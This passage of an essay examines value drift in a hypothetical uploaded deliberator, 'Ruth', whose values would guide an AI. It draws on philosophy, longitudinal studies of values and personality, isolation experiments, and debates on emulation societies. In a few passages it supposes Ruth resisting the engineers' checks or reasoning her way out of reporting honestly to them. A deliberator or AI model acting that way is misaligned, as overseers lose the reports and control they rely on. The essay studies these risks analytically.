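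Rosati makes a related objection, that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* replies by counting her personal ideals among her motives. If Ruth's ideals include never becoming selfish, the novel then conflicts with something that any idealization of her has to respect. This is a good reply if the ideals are those she held in year 1, but a converted Ruth has new ideals, which would protect her egoism equally well. Loeb (1995) is more pessimistic, arguing that no single theory can accommodate both of the intuitions that make full information attractive, one of which links a person's good to her motivation.

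The philosopher L. A. Paul considers the same problem from the chooser's point of view. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul observes that people usually make big decisions by imagining themselves in different futures and asking what kind of person they want to be. This is hard for a decision like having a child, which can change what parents care about in ways they can't foresee. Ruth will face many choices like that, especially if she can edit her own mind. Better forecasting would make them easier, but she could still be unsure which changes to accept, like the altruist in Carlsmith's example, who knows exactly what the novel will do to her and still doesn't know whether to read it.

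### Who checks the checker?

Since the facts don't determine which procedure to use, the engineers could let Ruth choose. Yudkowsky does something like this when he asks what we would want if we were "more the people we wished we were". Carlsmith finds three problems with relying on a person's present opinions about reflection.

- She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Telling her to settle it by the best method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on it using the best one.
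- Opinions about how to reflect get an authority that her other opinions don't. If Harriet has a sadistic wish for her co-worker to suffer and also wishes that she didn't, most people would let the second wish win, but both are just desires.
- Nothing can correct her choice of method. Some people would happily choose one that fixed their present errors for good, or agree to look at the whirling pixels.

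People criticize their methods by looking at where they lead. If a way of reflecting told Ruth to abandon her family, she might well reject the method instead. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard says that you can ask whether pursuing one value serves another that you are holding fixed. For example, she loves buying pretty dresses but also wants space in her bedroom. Even doubting your values because they might be wrong presupposes that you value being right. So Ruth can examine any of her values, but not all of them at once, and the result may depend on which ones she holds fixed.

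It would be circular for the engineers to use the procedure that Ruth would choose after reflecting well, because they need to know what reflecting well is before they can find out what she would choose. If they instead accepted any procedure that people approve of after going through it, the test would be far too easy to pass. Carlsmith notes that if he can brainwash you into maximizing paperclips, he can probably do it in a way that makes you regard the brainwashing as seeing the light. The egoist novel would also pass, since its readers are glad they read it.

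Each added check raises the question of whether another is needed. Suppose we define what is valuable for you as whatever ten copies of you would want after a thousand years, provided that another ten copies would approve each step after thinking for a thousand years. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and who checks the second group. He compares adding such requirements to a game of naming the largest number. In practice people stop when they run out of time or money, but if the procedure is supposed to define what is valuable, an arbitrary stopping point becomes part of the definition.

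Some alignment researchers respond that none of a person's standards should be fixed. She has standards for judging her values, further standards for judging those, and so on, and on their view all of them stay open to revision. This describes Ruth at her best quite well. But if she may revise everything, she may also revise the standards she would have used to recognize a revision as drift.

### Convergence, and living without it

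Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that, beyond some point, more time, copies and checks might stop changing the answer, and many different procedures might reach that same answer. Then it wouldn't matter much which procedure the engineers had chosen or in what order Ruth had read her books.

There is a little evidence from computer models of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted her particular judgements and her general principles until they fit together. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), the philosophers Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun model an agent that begins with a set of commitments. It chooses a theory to fit them, revises the commitments to fit the theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. At each step it maximizes a weighted score, which in their standard settings is:

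Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory covers the agent's current commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory gets many consequences from few principles, and faithfulness is higher when the agent keeps more of the commitments it started with.

With these weights, an agent loses little by abandoning its starting values. If the model covers seven sentences, giving up one initial commitment lowers the score by 0.10 × (1/7)², or about 0.002. Replacing two principles with a single principle that settles the same six sentences raises it by 0.55 × (1/6)², or about 0.015. The agent could therefore drop its concern for strangers because egoism is a simpler theory. Its final position would be coherent, so a test of coherence alone wouldn't detect the loss. A designer could give faithfulness more weight, but then the agent would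 also hold on to its early mistakes.

Andreas Freivogel used the same kind of model to study convergence in *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023). In his simulations, reflection increased agreement between agents who began with different views, but it didn't bring them all to the same result. These agents work with only a few sentences and have no moods, friends or memories, so the finding concerns the method more than people. Still, it counts against assuming that careful reflection alone removes path dependence.

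Carlsmith's second reply is to tolerate the indeterminacy. His possible idealized selves may disagree, but few of them are likely to devote themselves to eating bricks or maximizing helium. If none of the remotely plausible ones would torture cats, then torturing cats is a mistake for him, even if they disagree about things he can't understand. If the engineers could run Ruth's deliberation many times with her books in different orders, they might trust whatever all the answers had in common. That could rule out some catastrophes but might give them very little guidance on what to do instead, and a plan like Christiano's needs a complete ranking of outcomes.

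Some people think it is rational to bet on convergence anyway. They argue that if reflection converges, you lose by keeping your present convictions, and if it doesn't, no end point is better than another, so you lose nothing by reflecting. One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this holds only for people who don't yet know what they care about, because somebody with firm convictions can lose something worth fighting for and get an arbitrary result. Carlsmith agreed that greater confidence seems to favour more conservative kinds of reflection, and suspected that conservatism might be reasonable for almost everybody. The objection applies to Ruth, whom the team picked for the values she already has.

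Carlsmith ends closer to existentialism. He regards his hypothetical selves as advisers and thinks he has to choose which of them to follow. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self and the procedure that produced it. But the friend could not do so if an AI had been built to obey the procedure's output, so under indirect normativity the designers have to decide before the deliberation whose later opinion will count.

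### Should we just let values drift?

Drift and learning are so hard to tell apart that perhaps nobody should try to defend the distinction. LessWrong's *Value drift*, a page that collects essays from the forum, describes drift as a change in values or goals over time, often in ways that nobody originally intended, which would include most of growing up. One of the essays on the page, Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Let Values Drift* (2019), argues that worry about drift is largely a confusion. Worley thinks a value is a habit of judging certain actions good, which people name after observing the pattern, rather than a thing that a person possesses. In his view, altruists are altruists because the conditions of their lives made them so, and if those conditions change, he would let the altruists change too. He also points out that most of us would object if racists arranged incentives to keep each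 other racist despite contrary evidence, and argues that altruists shouldn't do the equivalent.

The comparison with racists is a fair warning against shielding values from evidence, but the rest of the argument would count against protecting any value at all. One critic replied that every value has causes that could have gone differently. He said his own opposition to killing came from an evolutionary accident, and that he intended to act on it anyway. Another critic said Worley conflated being persuaded by a new moral argument, which brings you closer to your idealized values, with having your brain rewired by a cosmic ray, which doesn't. But the cosmic ray is an easy case, and appealing to idealized values can't settle a case like the novel, where the dispute is about which idealization to use.

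A stricter rule allows changes of means but not of ends. A participant in a discussion of RogerDearnaley's *What's Your P(WEIRD)?* (2026), another LessWrong essay, defended this rule. If you want all humans to flourish but believe that some group is subhuman, meeting them may correct that belief. You will then treat them differently, but your final goal will be the same. The participant argued that facts alone can't give a rational agent new final goals, so he would count almost any change in them as bad. By this rule the novel causes drift, because it corrects no factual mistake.

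Dearnaley replied that human goals don't come sorted into means and ends. Dying people still ask for water, as if drinking mattered for its own sake, although thirst evolved to keep people alive. People also pay hundreds of dollars a month for Ozempic, which weakens hunger, in order to be healthier or slimmer. They are altering a goal that is built into their bodies as an end. A ban on changing ends would stop them, and it would also stop Ruth from getting rid of a hatred she is ashamed of.

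Whether drift is worth preventing also depends on how much power the person has. One commenter on Worley's essay noted that the usual argument for keeping your values is that your future self will then keep pursuing them. This matters little for an ordinary person, whose future values don't control the world, but a great deal for an AI with significant influence over the future, or for Ruth if such an AI will obey her.

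In a related discussion, a resident of the San Francisco Bay Area said that seeing extreme inequality every day had made it hard to feel as frustrated by it as before. No argument had caused this, and it felt more like getting used to something than changing one's mind. Worley answered that the person's values probably hadn't changed, since somebody whose values had really changed wouldn't be worried. The resident asked whether a person who stops giving money to distant people still values them as much as before. Both had a point, since the worry suggests that the resident still held the same standards, even though the feeling that used to support them had faded. If the fading went on for another three hundred years, the worry might fade too, so engineers who wanted to use it as a warning would have to ask Ruth early and often.

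## What changes one person's values over a long time?

Adults' values usually change slowly. Psychologists have tracked them for up to 26 years, and have compared people's personality traits, such as conscientiousness, across gaps of up to 63 years. If Ruth deliberated for a thousand years, the ordinary causes of change would act on her for much longer than anyone has measured. Causes that have little time to act in a human lifetime would also affect her.

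### What long-running surveys have found

Most of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorted human values into ten types, including benevolence, security, power and stimulation. People rate how important each value is to them, and researchers ask them again years later. Researchers usually report a rank-order correlation, which measures whether people who first rated a value higher than other people did still do so later. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if the first ratings don't help predict the second.

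Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found an average correlation of 0.44 between their value ratings at the start and end. If one person cared more about security than another in 2008, a correlation of that size implies about a 65% chance that the same was true in 2020, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. The chance would be 50% if the order had been completely reshuffled.

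Surveys only one to three years apart correlated at just 0.53. People's values are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation probably comes from passing moods, careless answers and a crude questionnaire, which measured stimulation and power with one question each. Lasting change then lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.44 over longer gaps.

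*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed people in their twenties, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues) surveyed high-school students. The longest studies concern personality. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) compared Americans' descriptions of themselves in adolescence and 50 years later, and *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up Scots whose teachers had rated them as children.

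| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues, teenagers | 465, aged 15–18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues, young adults | 270, aged 20–28 | 4 years, twice | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599, aged 16–84 at the start | 12 years | 0.44 |
| *Sixteen going on sixty six* | 1,795, from adolescence | 50 years | 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error |
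| Harris and colleagues | 174, from age 14 | 63 years | none significantly above zero |

The Scottish result is less alarming than it looks, because the study's method could hardly have found much stability. Teachers rated the children on six characteristics, including perseverance and stability of moods. At 77 the participants rated themselves, and a friend or relative rated them too. Those two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 even though they were made at the same time, so a teacher in 1950 might have given quite different scores even to somebody who never changed. When Harris and colleagues allowed for differences between raters in a statistical model, the estimate for stability of moods rose to 0.26. Conscientiousness came out at 0.22 and narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other four characteristics showed no clear stability.

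The two longest studies also begin in adolescence, when people change fast, whereas Ruth is a retired judge. Two reviews disagree about how much her age helps. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and found that the correlation between personality measurements taken about seven years apart rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) analysed newer data on 178,503 people and found little evidence that stability increases after 25. If the newer review is right, choosing a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old protects the team less than the older one suggested.

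Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australians twice, two years apart. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be, but strong personality traits were no more stable than weak ones. Ruth's love of her family might therefore outlast her taste for courtroom ceremony.

### The same rank can hide different values

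A rank-order correlation can be perfect even if everybody's values have changed. If all 1,599 people in the Dutch panel had come to care less about strangers by the same amount, their order would be the same. The engineers have nobody to rank Ruth against, and they care about what her values are, so they need evidence about how the content of a person's values changes.

Some studies compare a person's own list of priorities at two dates. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation between the two lists was 0.61. It was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for the youngest generation, and a few people's lists almost reversed. Part of the similarity exists only because most people rank kindness well above power. Among the teenagers in the Italian-led study, the similarity averaged 0.66 overall, but 0.45 when Vecchione and colleagues looked only at how each teenager differed from the typical one.

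Researchers can also check whether a whole group's values move in one direction. The youngest Dutch generation came to care more about benevolence, security and independence and less about excitement and power. Their parents' and grandparents' generations changed less, and no generation changed how much it valued pleasure. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values kept changing slowly from the late twenties to the mid-forties in two German samples, one of highly educated peace activists and their sympathizers. Between 1999 and 2017, the average rating that the activists and sympathizers gave to conservation values (social order, politeness and respect for tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from −1 to 7.

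Steady trends like that explained little of the change in individuals. Over 40% of the variation in the activists' ratings came from changes within the same person, but straight-line trends accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the variation. Most of the movement was up and down, or was noise. This fits the model of a pull towards a centre better than steady movement away, although 18 years is a short time to tell them apart.

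These studies measure how far values change, and an unknown part of that change is drift. An activist who marched against missiles in 1985 and valued politeness highly in 2017 may have learned that movements fall apart when their members are rude to each other, or she may have grown comfortable and stopped minding things that should still bother her. The questionnaires would record the same change in both cases, because nobody asked the younger activists which changes they would accept.

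### Ruth will probably underestimate how much she will change

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked 2,717 adults to rate ten of Schwartz's values. Some then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, the change 30-year-olds expected by age 40 with the change 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. People generally remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. The gap narrowed with age but was still present in people over 50.

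An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed up with participants to see whether their predictions came true. The 40-year-olds might also have exaggerated how much they had changed. Another project partly answers this for personality, because it tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Their actual stability was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means no change. In the Quoidbach study, memories implied a stability of 0.51 and predictions implied 0.65. The two projects used different questionnaires, so the close match between memory and reality is only suggestive.

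Another objection is that someone who thinks she is equally likely to become more or less cautious might sensibly predict no change, even though she is almost certain to change. If she filled in a questionnaire as her future self, she would look overconfident that she will stay the same, when she is only unsure of the direction. But the researchers also asked 1,163 people how much they would change as a person, without asking how, and the predicted change was again smaller than the remembered change. So the objection probably doesn't explain all of the illusion.

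Ruth's confidence that her values are stable gives the engineers only weak evidence that they are. She might accept that people need protection from drift and still think that she has mostly finished changing. In another of the experiments, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play the following week. Ruth could make the same mistake by designing an institution for tastes that she will have lost by the time it opens.

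### Does expertise make moral judgments steadier?

Ruth has spent her career trying not to let irrelevant details affect her judgment, but this training may not protect her from the effects of the order in which she considers cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave several moral dilemmas in varying orders to professional philosophers, whose training is similar to hers, and to other academics and non-academics. In one dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, you can save them by pushing one person into its path. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else.

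The order of the cases also affected the general principles that the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine holds that harming somebody as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The effect on principles matters more for a long deliberation than the effect on judgments about trolleys, because Ruth will forget most of her verdicts on particular cases but will write down a principle and apply it to thousands of new ones. If the order of her reading in year 8 decides which principle she adopts, that accident can still affect her work in year 800.

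In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether reflection reduces order effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. The order effects were no smaller for these participants. They were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it.

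A brief pause in a questionnaire is weak evidence about ten years of thought, and Ruth could do things these participants could not, such as returning to a question after forgetting the order in which she first met it. Nobody has run an experiment on reflection that long. But the findings count against relying on expertise alone, because the experts evidently didn't notice an influence they would have rejected if they had seen it.

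### How a long project changes the person doing it

Ruth has no separate store of values that she could protect while she learns new ways to think. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes the same view of people. Several kinds of change become more likely the longer she works.

A person can come to value a means as an end in itself. Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) describes motives that outlive their original purpose, like that of a retired sailor who still longs for the sea. This happens through ordinary habit, as a person who works on a means every day gets satisfaction and self-respect from doing it well and thinks about the original end only occasionally. Suppose that in year 5 Ruth starts an archive to help her catch mistakes in her own arguments. By year 90 she has spent more time on the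 archive than she ever spent as a judge, and she rejects a simpler way of catching mistakes because it would make the archive obsolete. This kind of drift is easy to miss because what she says has not changed, and she could still state the archive's purpose if anybody asked.

Forgetting the reason for a commitment can have nearly the opposite effect, since Ruth may abandon a commitment she still needs. In year 4, she notices that praise from her software assistants is making her careless, and she forbids them to praise her. By year 350, she remembers the rule but not the embarrassing month that led to it, and she finds working without praise dreary. Her notes say that praise made her careless, but even a perfect record could not make her feel what she felt when she found her mistakes, so the reason may no longer persuade her. The end-of-history finding makes her more likely to drop the rule,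 since she is likely to see the Ruth who needed it as an immature version of herself.

Rationalization gets easier with time, too. Someone who wants a conclusion looks for arguments until one convinces her, and then stops. Suppose Ruth wants to believe that insects cannot suffer, because otherwise she would have to give up a plan she has worked on for decades. Suppose also that each bad argument for that view has a 1% chance of fooling her. Her chance of being fooled at least once is about 10% after 10 arguments and over 99% after 500. A living judge would retire before she got through 500 arguments on one question, but Ruth has time for them all. Her distrust of flattering conclusions helps only if she notices which conclusion she wants. She could protect herself better by deciding in advance how long to search, and by spending as long on arguments for the opposite view.

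A mistaken philosophical insight can change a person's values without any such motive. In year 260, Ruth might come across a subtle argument that nobody persists from one day to the next, check it carefully, find nothing wrong and accept it. She might then reason that promises bind nobody, because the person who made the promise no longer exists, and so she need not keep her own promise to report honestly to the engineers. A more cautious Ruth would treat this result as evidence that one of the premises is false, as people often do with arguments that have terrible conclusions. But she cannot reject every argument with an unwelcome conclusion, since some moral progress has come from accepting one. Either decision affects how she judges the next argument. If she gives up the ordinary view of promises, she loses one of the intuitions that might have warned her about a similar mistake.

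Philosophical work may also favour values that are easy to put into words. Ruth can write pages about suffering and freedom, both of which she cares about. She also enjoys gardens, bad puns and the way her sister tells a story, but these rarely appear as premises in arguments. After two centuries of redrafting her answer, she might leave them out without ever deciding that they don't matter. A future designed from her draft could then be fair and painless but very dull.

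Other changes come from situations unlike any in which her values formed. Ruth learned what death means from people who died once. As an upload, she has to decide whether it is wrong to end a copy of herself that has existed for ten minutes and would lose only ten minutes of memory. Her instincts give no clear answer, and she decides it is much like forgetting a dull afternoon. As a judge, she is used to reasoning from precedent. In year 30 she ends a copy that has run for a week, because a week is not so different from a day, and in year 100 she ends one that has run for a year and has asked to continue. Each decision follows fairly naturally from the last, but the Ruth of year 1 would have been appalled by the third. If the precedents were unsound, she has no experience that would show her the mistake.

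### What isolation does to people

Other people keep a person's values in use. Ruth's concern for her sister consists partly of memories and beliefs, but also of what she feels when her sister calls. Friends remind her of what she used to say and object when she becomes callous or strange. If she works alone, she loses all of this, and she may not miss it, because nobody is there to tell her that she has changed.

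The best-known long isolation experiment is Mars-500, in which six men lived in a sealed facility in Moscow for 520 days to simulate a flight to Mars and back. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner et al., 2014) reports regular tests of the crew throughout the mission, and the men's reactions differed widely. Two showed no behavioural disturbance or distress at any point. One reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, mostly at low levels. The two who were most stressed and exhausted accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, and one of them developed lasting insomnia that affected his alertness.

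The crew also reported five times as many conflicts with mission control as with each other. The engineers would have a similar role to mission control, and Ruth might come to see them as people who make demands without understanding her situation. She might then resist their checks, even if her moral opinions had not otherwise changed.

The experiment cannot show how isolation changes people's values, because the tests measured mood, sleep, conflict and alertness. It was also a mild case, since the men had volunteered, had each other's company, and knew when it would end. Ruth's thousand years would last about 700 times as long. Even so, the six men reacted differently despite careful selection, which makes it hard to predict from the average person how a particular deliberator will cope. A good interview before the start might not reveal who will develop insomnia. Company could help Ruth,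 although a group brings its own pressures.

### What an upload escapes, and what it adds

An upload can avoid some ordinary causes of change, such as disease and ageing. Harris and colleagues left out three participants with dementia because the disease can alter personality so much. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found that the stability of personality traits declines in later life in both Australian and German data. The oldest people in the Dutch panel seemed slightly less stable in their values than the baby boomers, though the difference could be due to chance. Leijen and colleagues suggest that facing death may change what people care about, or that cognitive decline may make the questions harder to answer. Ruth would avoid most of these effects if engineers ran her without simulating disease or further ageing,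 but she would still start with whatever changes seventy years had already made to her brain.

In return, she faces faults in the emulation. Obvious faults are less worrying, because engineers would soon notice if Ruth could not finish a sentence. A small, consistent error could do more harm. Suppose the software slightly underestimates how strongly the brain responds to other people's distress, and the response weakens by 0.1% a year as she learns. After ten years it would still have 99% of its original strength, and tests of her behaviour would probably not detect the difference. It would fall to about 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years, and Ruth would experience the change as becoming calmer.

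Running fast would isolate Ruth even if the engineers let her talk to people outside. At a thousand times normal speed, a ten-second pause before her sister replied would last nearly three hours for Ruth. She could leave messages and return later for the replies, as people did when letters took weeks, but she could not have an ordinary conversation with anyone at normal speed.

For an upload, the largest new cause of value change may be easy self-editing. A living person who wants to feel less grief or boredom has to rely on therapy, drugs or time, which all work slowly enough for her friends to notice and object. An upload might do it in a minute. Suppose Ruth, who has no interest in changing her values, turns down her boredom so that she can finish a tedious proof. Boredom had also helped her notice when a line of work was leading nowhere, and now that she feels less of it, she sees no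 harm in turning it down again. Each edit changes the person who will judge the next one, so a series of small, sensible-looking edits can lead her to values she would never have chosen in one step.

### From decades to centuries

A simple but possibly misleading way to estimate long-term change in values is to extrapolate from the rate over ten or twenty years. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), on the psychology blog Replication Index, estimates the year-to-year stability of personality traits at 0.98 after correcting for unreliable measurement, which means that the correlation with a person's starting position falls by 2% each year. The rate in the Dutch values data is almost the same, with the correlation falling from 0.53 after one year to 0.44 after twelve, or about 1.7% a year.

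If the rate stayed constant, the correlation would be 0.36 after 50 years, fairly close to the 0.31 in *Sixteen going on sixty six*. After a thousand years it would be practically zero. But the rate may not be constant, according to *Personality over Time* (2021), a later post on the same blog that gets 0.96 a year from some older studies. People may have some permanent part, perhaps a temperament, that keeps the correlation from falling below a minimum. The second column below assumes a minimum of 0.20, with everything above that shrinking by a little over 3% a year.

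| Years | Constant 2% fall | Permanent part of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

No existing study is precise enough to show which of these columns is correct, and Replication Index notes that studies lasting ten years or more are rare. Even the correct column would only partly answer the engineers' question, because the correlation measures only how well Ruth's starting place among other people predicts her final place. If it were zero, she might still be as kind as most people, or everyone in the study might have become cruel.

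Larger surveys would help detect rare, sudden changes. The Dutch panel covers about 19,000 years of life in total, so a kind of conversion that happened once in every thousand years of life would have happened to about 19 of its members. But those years are spread across 1,599 people, none of whom lived past an ordinary old age. They provide no evidence about a mind in its three-hundredth year, when it has more memories than any brain has ever held and everybody who knew it at the start has died. Such a mind may become steadily more settled, or it may stay stable for two centuries and then change quickly. A trial of Ruth would have to run well past a human lifetime before the engineers could begin to tell which.

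## Does a group of uploads drift less than one person?

A group of uploads can protect its members from some kinds of drift, especially drift caused by loneliness or by mistakes that nobody else checks. But the group's values can also change while every member's values stay the same, because some members multiply faster or gain more influence than others. Whether being in a group helps Ruth therefore depends on who joins her and what determines how many copies each member gets.

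### What colleagues can do for Ruth

Suppose the engineers give Ruth nine colleagues who run at her speed. She can have ordinary conversations again, which she couldn't have with her living relatives. Colleagues who have known her for a century will also notice if she stops making bad puns or becomes cold towards strangers.

Colleagues can also share the work. If Ruth works alone, she has to learn moral philosophy, psychology to stay sane, and computer security to write safe software. Each kind of training may change how she thinks. In a group, she can leave security to someone who enjoys it.

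Disagreement is probably the most valuable thing a group offers. If Ruth wants to believe that insects cannot suffer because her plan depends on it, a colleague whose plans don't depend on it has less reason to accept a bad argument. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of missing a particular mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they are five copies of Ruth with the same blind spot, it could be as high as 20%.

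Whether sharing the work reduces drift depends on how corruption spreads. Suppose ten people divide 10,000 steps equally, with the earlier risk of 0.1% per step. Each has a 37% chance of finishing her 1,000 steps with her values intact. If their risks are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them does. The chance that all ten do is only 0.0045%, the same as Ruth's chance alone. The group does much better than Ruth if one sound member can correct the others, perhaps through voting or supervision. It does no better if one corrupted member can spoil the answer. It could do worse if members can corrupt each other, since any of the ten might adopt a creed and convert the rest to it.

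### How a group changes when nobody in it does

Suppose the society contains two lineages, each made up of all the copies descended from one scanned person. Ruth dislikes copying herself for trivial tasks. Victor doesn't mind, and his lineage grows 1% faster than hers in each period. If the lineages start at equal size, then after n periods there are 1.01ⁿ copies of Victor for every copy of Ruth, and Victor's copies make up 1.01ⁿ/(1 + 1.01ⁿ) of the population.

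| Periods | Victor's share if he starts with half | Victor's share if he starts with one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 95% |

No individual has changed her mind in this example, so comparing every upload with its original snapshot would show no drift. Yet a society that began with equal numbers of Ruths and Victors would now have about 21,000 Victors for every Ruth. The case where Victor starts as one upload in 1,000 is more worrying in practice, because his lineage would still look negligible after 100 periods. By the time anyone had a reason to limit it, its members might have enough influence to block the limit.

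The engineers could fix the number of copies in each lineage, but influence can grow in other ways. Victor's copies might earn more computing time, train more students or write more of the documents that everyone else reads. The table also applies to any of these if his share grows by 1% per period relative to hers.

Selection also acts before the deliberation begins, when somebody decides whom to scan. The economist Robin Hanson, who has described in detail what a competitive society of emulations might be like, expects most of them to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs. They would be focused workaholics, as able as Olympic medallists or heads of state, and would spend half or more of their waking hours working for wages that barely paid for their existence. Most would be comfortable splitting off a copy that would do a task for a few hours and then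 end.

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had not taken his own assumption far enough. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity, Caplan expected them to choose the most robot-like people, who have little personal life and serve without complaint. He thought most of Hanson's detailed picture was therefore roughly the opposite of the truth.

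The two economists disagree about which traits employers would select, but selecting for either set would distort a deliberation about what makes life good. The population might agree almost unanimously that leisure matters little and that ending a copy after two hours is harmless. They would agree because employers had not copied people who thought otherwise, rather than because they had reflected on the question.

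Engineers who never think about wages could make a similar mistake. If they want colleagues who can work with Ruth for centuries, they will probably choose patient and agreeable people. Ten such people might get on very well but all be reluctant to tell a friend that she has become strange. Adding more people through the same interviews would not help, because they would be selected for the same weakness.

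### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that selection among emulations would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group has an economic advantage because its members are willing to be deleted. People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, bored or distracted they are. A superorganism could save one of its members at her best, start a fresh copy for every short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations who cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

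He expects a larger gain from experiments on training. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could also test changes to the emulation software, though most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Because each generation starts from the best of the last, the gains build up.

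Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable to them. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Other people might think deletion is death and accept it anyway, like a soldier who is willing to die for her country. Shulman suggests that such a person might be willing to be deleted a hundred million times if enough copies remained to take up her life's projects.

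As long as an emulation earned more than its computer cost to rent, somebody would have a reason to make another copy, until wages only just covered the hardware. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for the machines they ran on. A country might forbid this copying, but a rival that allowed it could quickly become far richer if emulation economies doubled in size within weeks, as Shulman considers possible.

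In a superorganism, each copy works for a short time and is then replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, so its values hardly have time to change. The group's values can still change whenever somebody chooses a new saved state to copy, and the whole society's values can change as one superorganism displaces another. Shulman warns that intense competition could force lineages to adopt alterations that raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values, since a lineage that refused might not survive.

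Shulman also thinks superorganisms could help to stop this. Billions of copies with the same stable values could enforce a ban on dangerous experiments. Even superorganisms that distrusted each other could police a treaty with joint inspection teams, whose members would regularly revert to saved states so that they could not carry secrets home. But the same methods could enforce a permanent tyranny just as well as a liberal constitution. He therefore suggests that humanity might do best to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations for benevolence. Whoever selects them would need to be very careful, because a superorganism would preserve any flaw they missed.

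Hanson doubts that shared values are worth the effort they take. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that successful organisms and organizations usually share values strongly only on small scales, such as within one brain or team rather than across a whole species or nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

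He adds that a society of brief copies from one central emulation would innovate much less. Copies that learned different jobs could not easily merge what they had learned into one mind, and the best all-rounder might be worse at each job than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the coordination more cheaply, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy was made. Hanson accepts that workers in similar jobs would often be copies of the same highly trained emulation, which would make it a little easier for them to agree.

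This is a good argument against expecting one superorganism to take over a civilization. It is much less reassuring about drift, because Victor's lineage in the table needed only a slightly higher rate of copying, not shared loyalty. Hanson's point about learning also matters more for deliberators than for workers. If every Ruth ended after a day and started again from the same snapshot, the society would keep her values but learn very little unless somebody updated the snapshot, and that person would then control the group's values.

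### Status and the plasticity of values

People who live together also influence each other's wants. In *How Plastic Are Values?*, Hanson discusses a book by Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves. Henrich argues that people notice from an early age whom others pay attention to, and copy those prestigious people, including their preferences.

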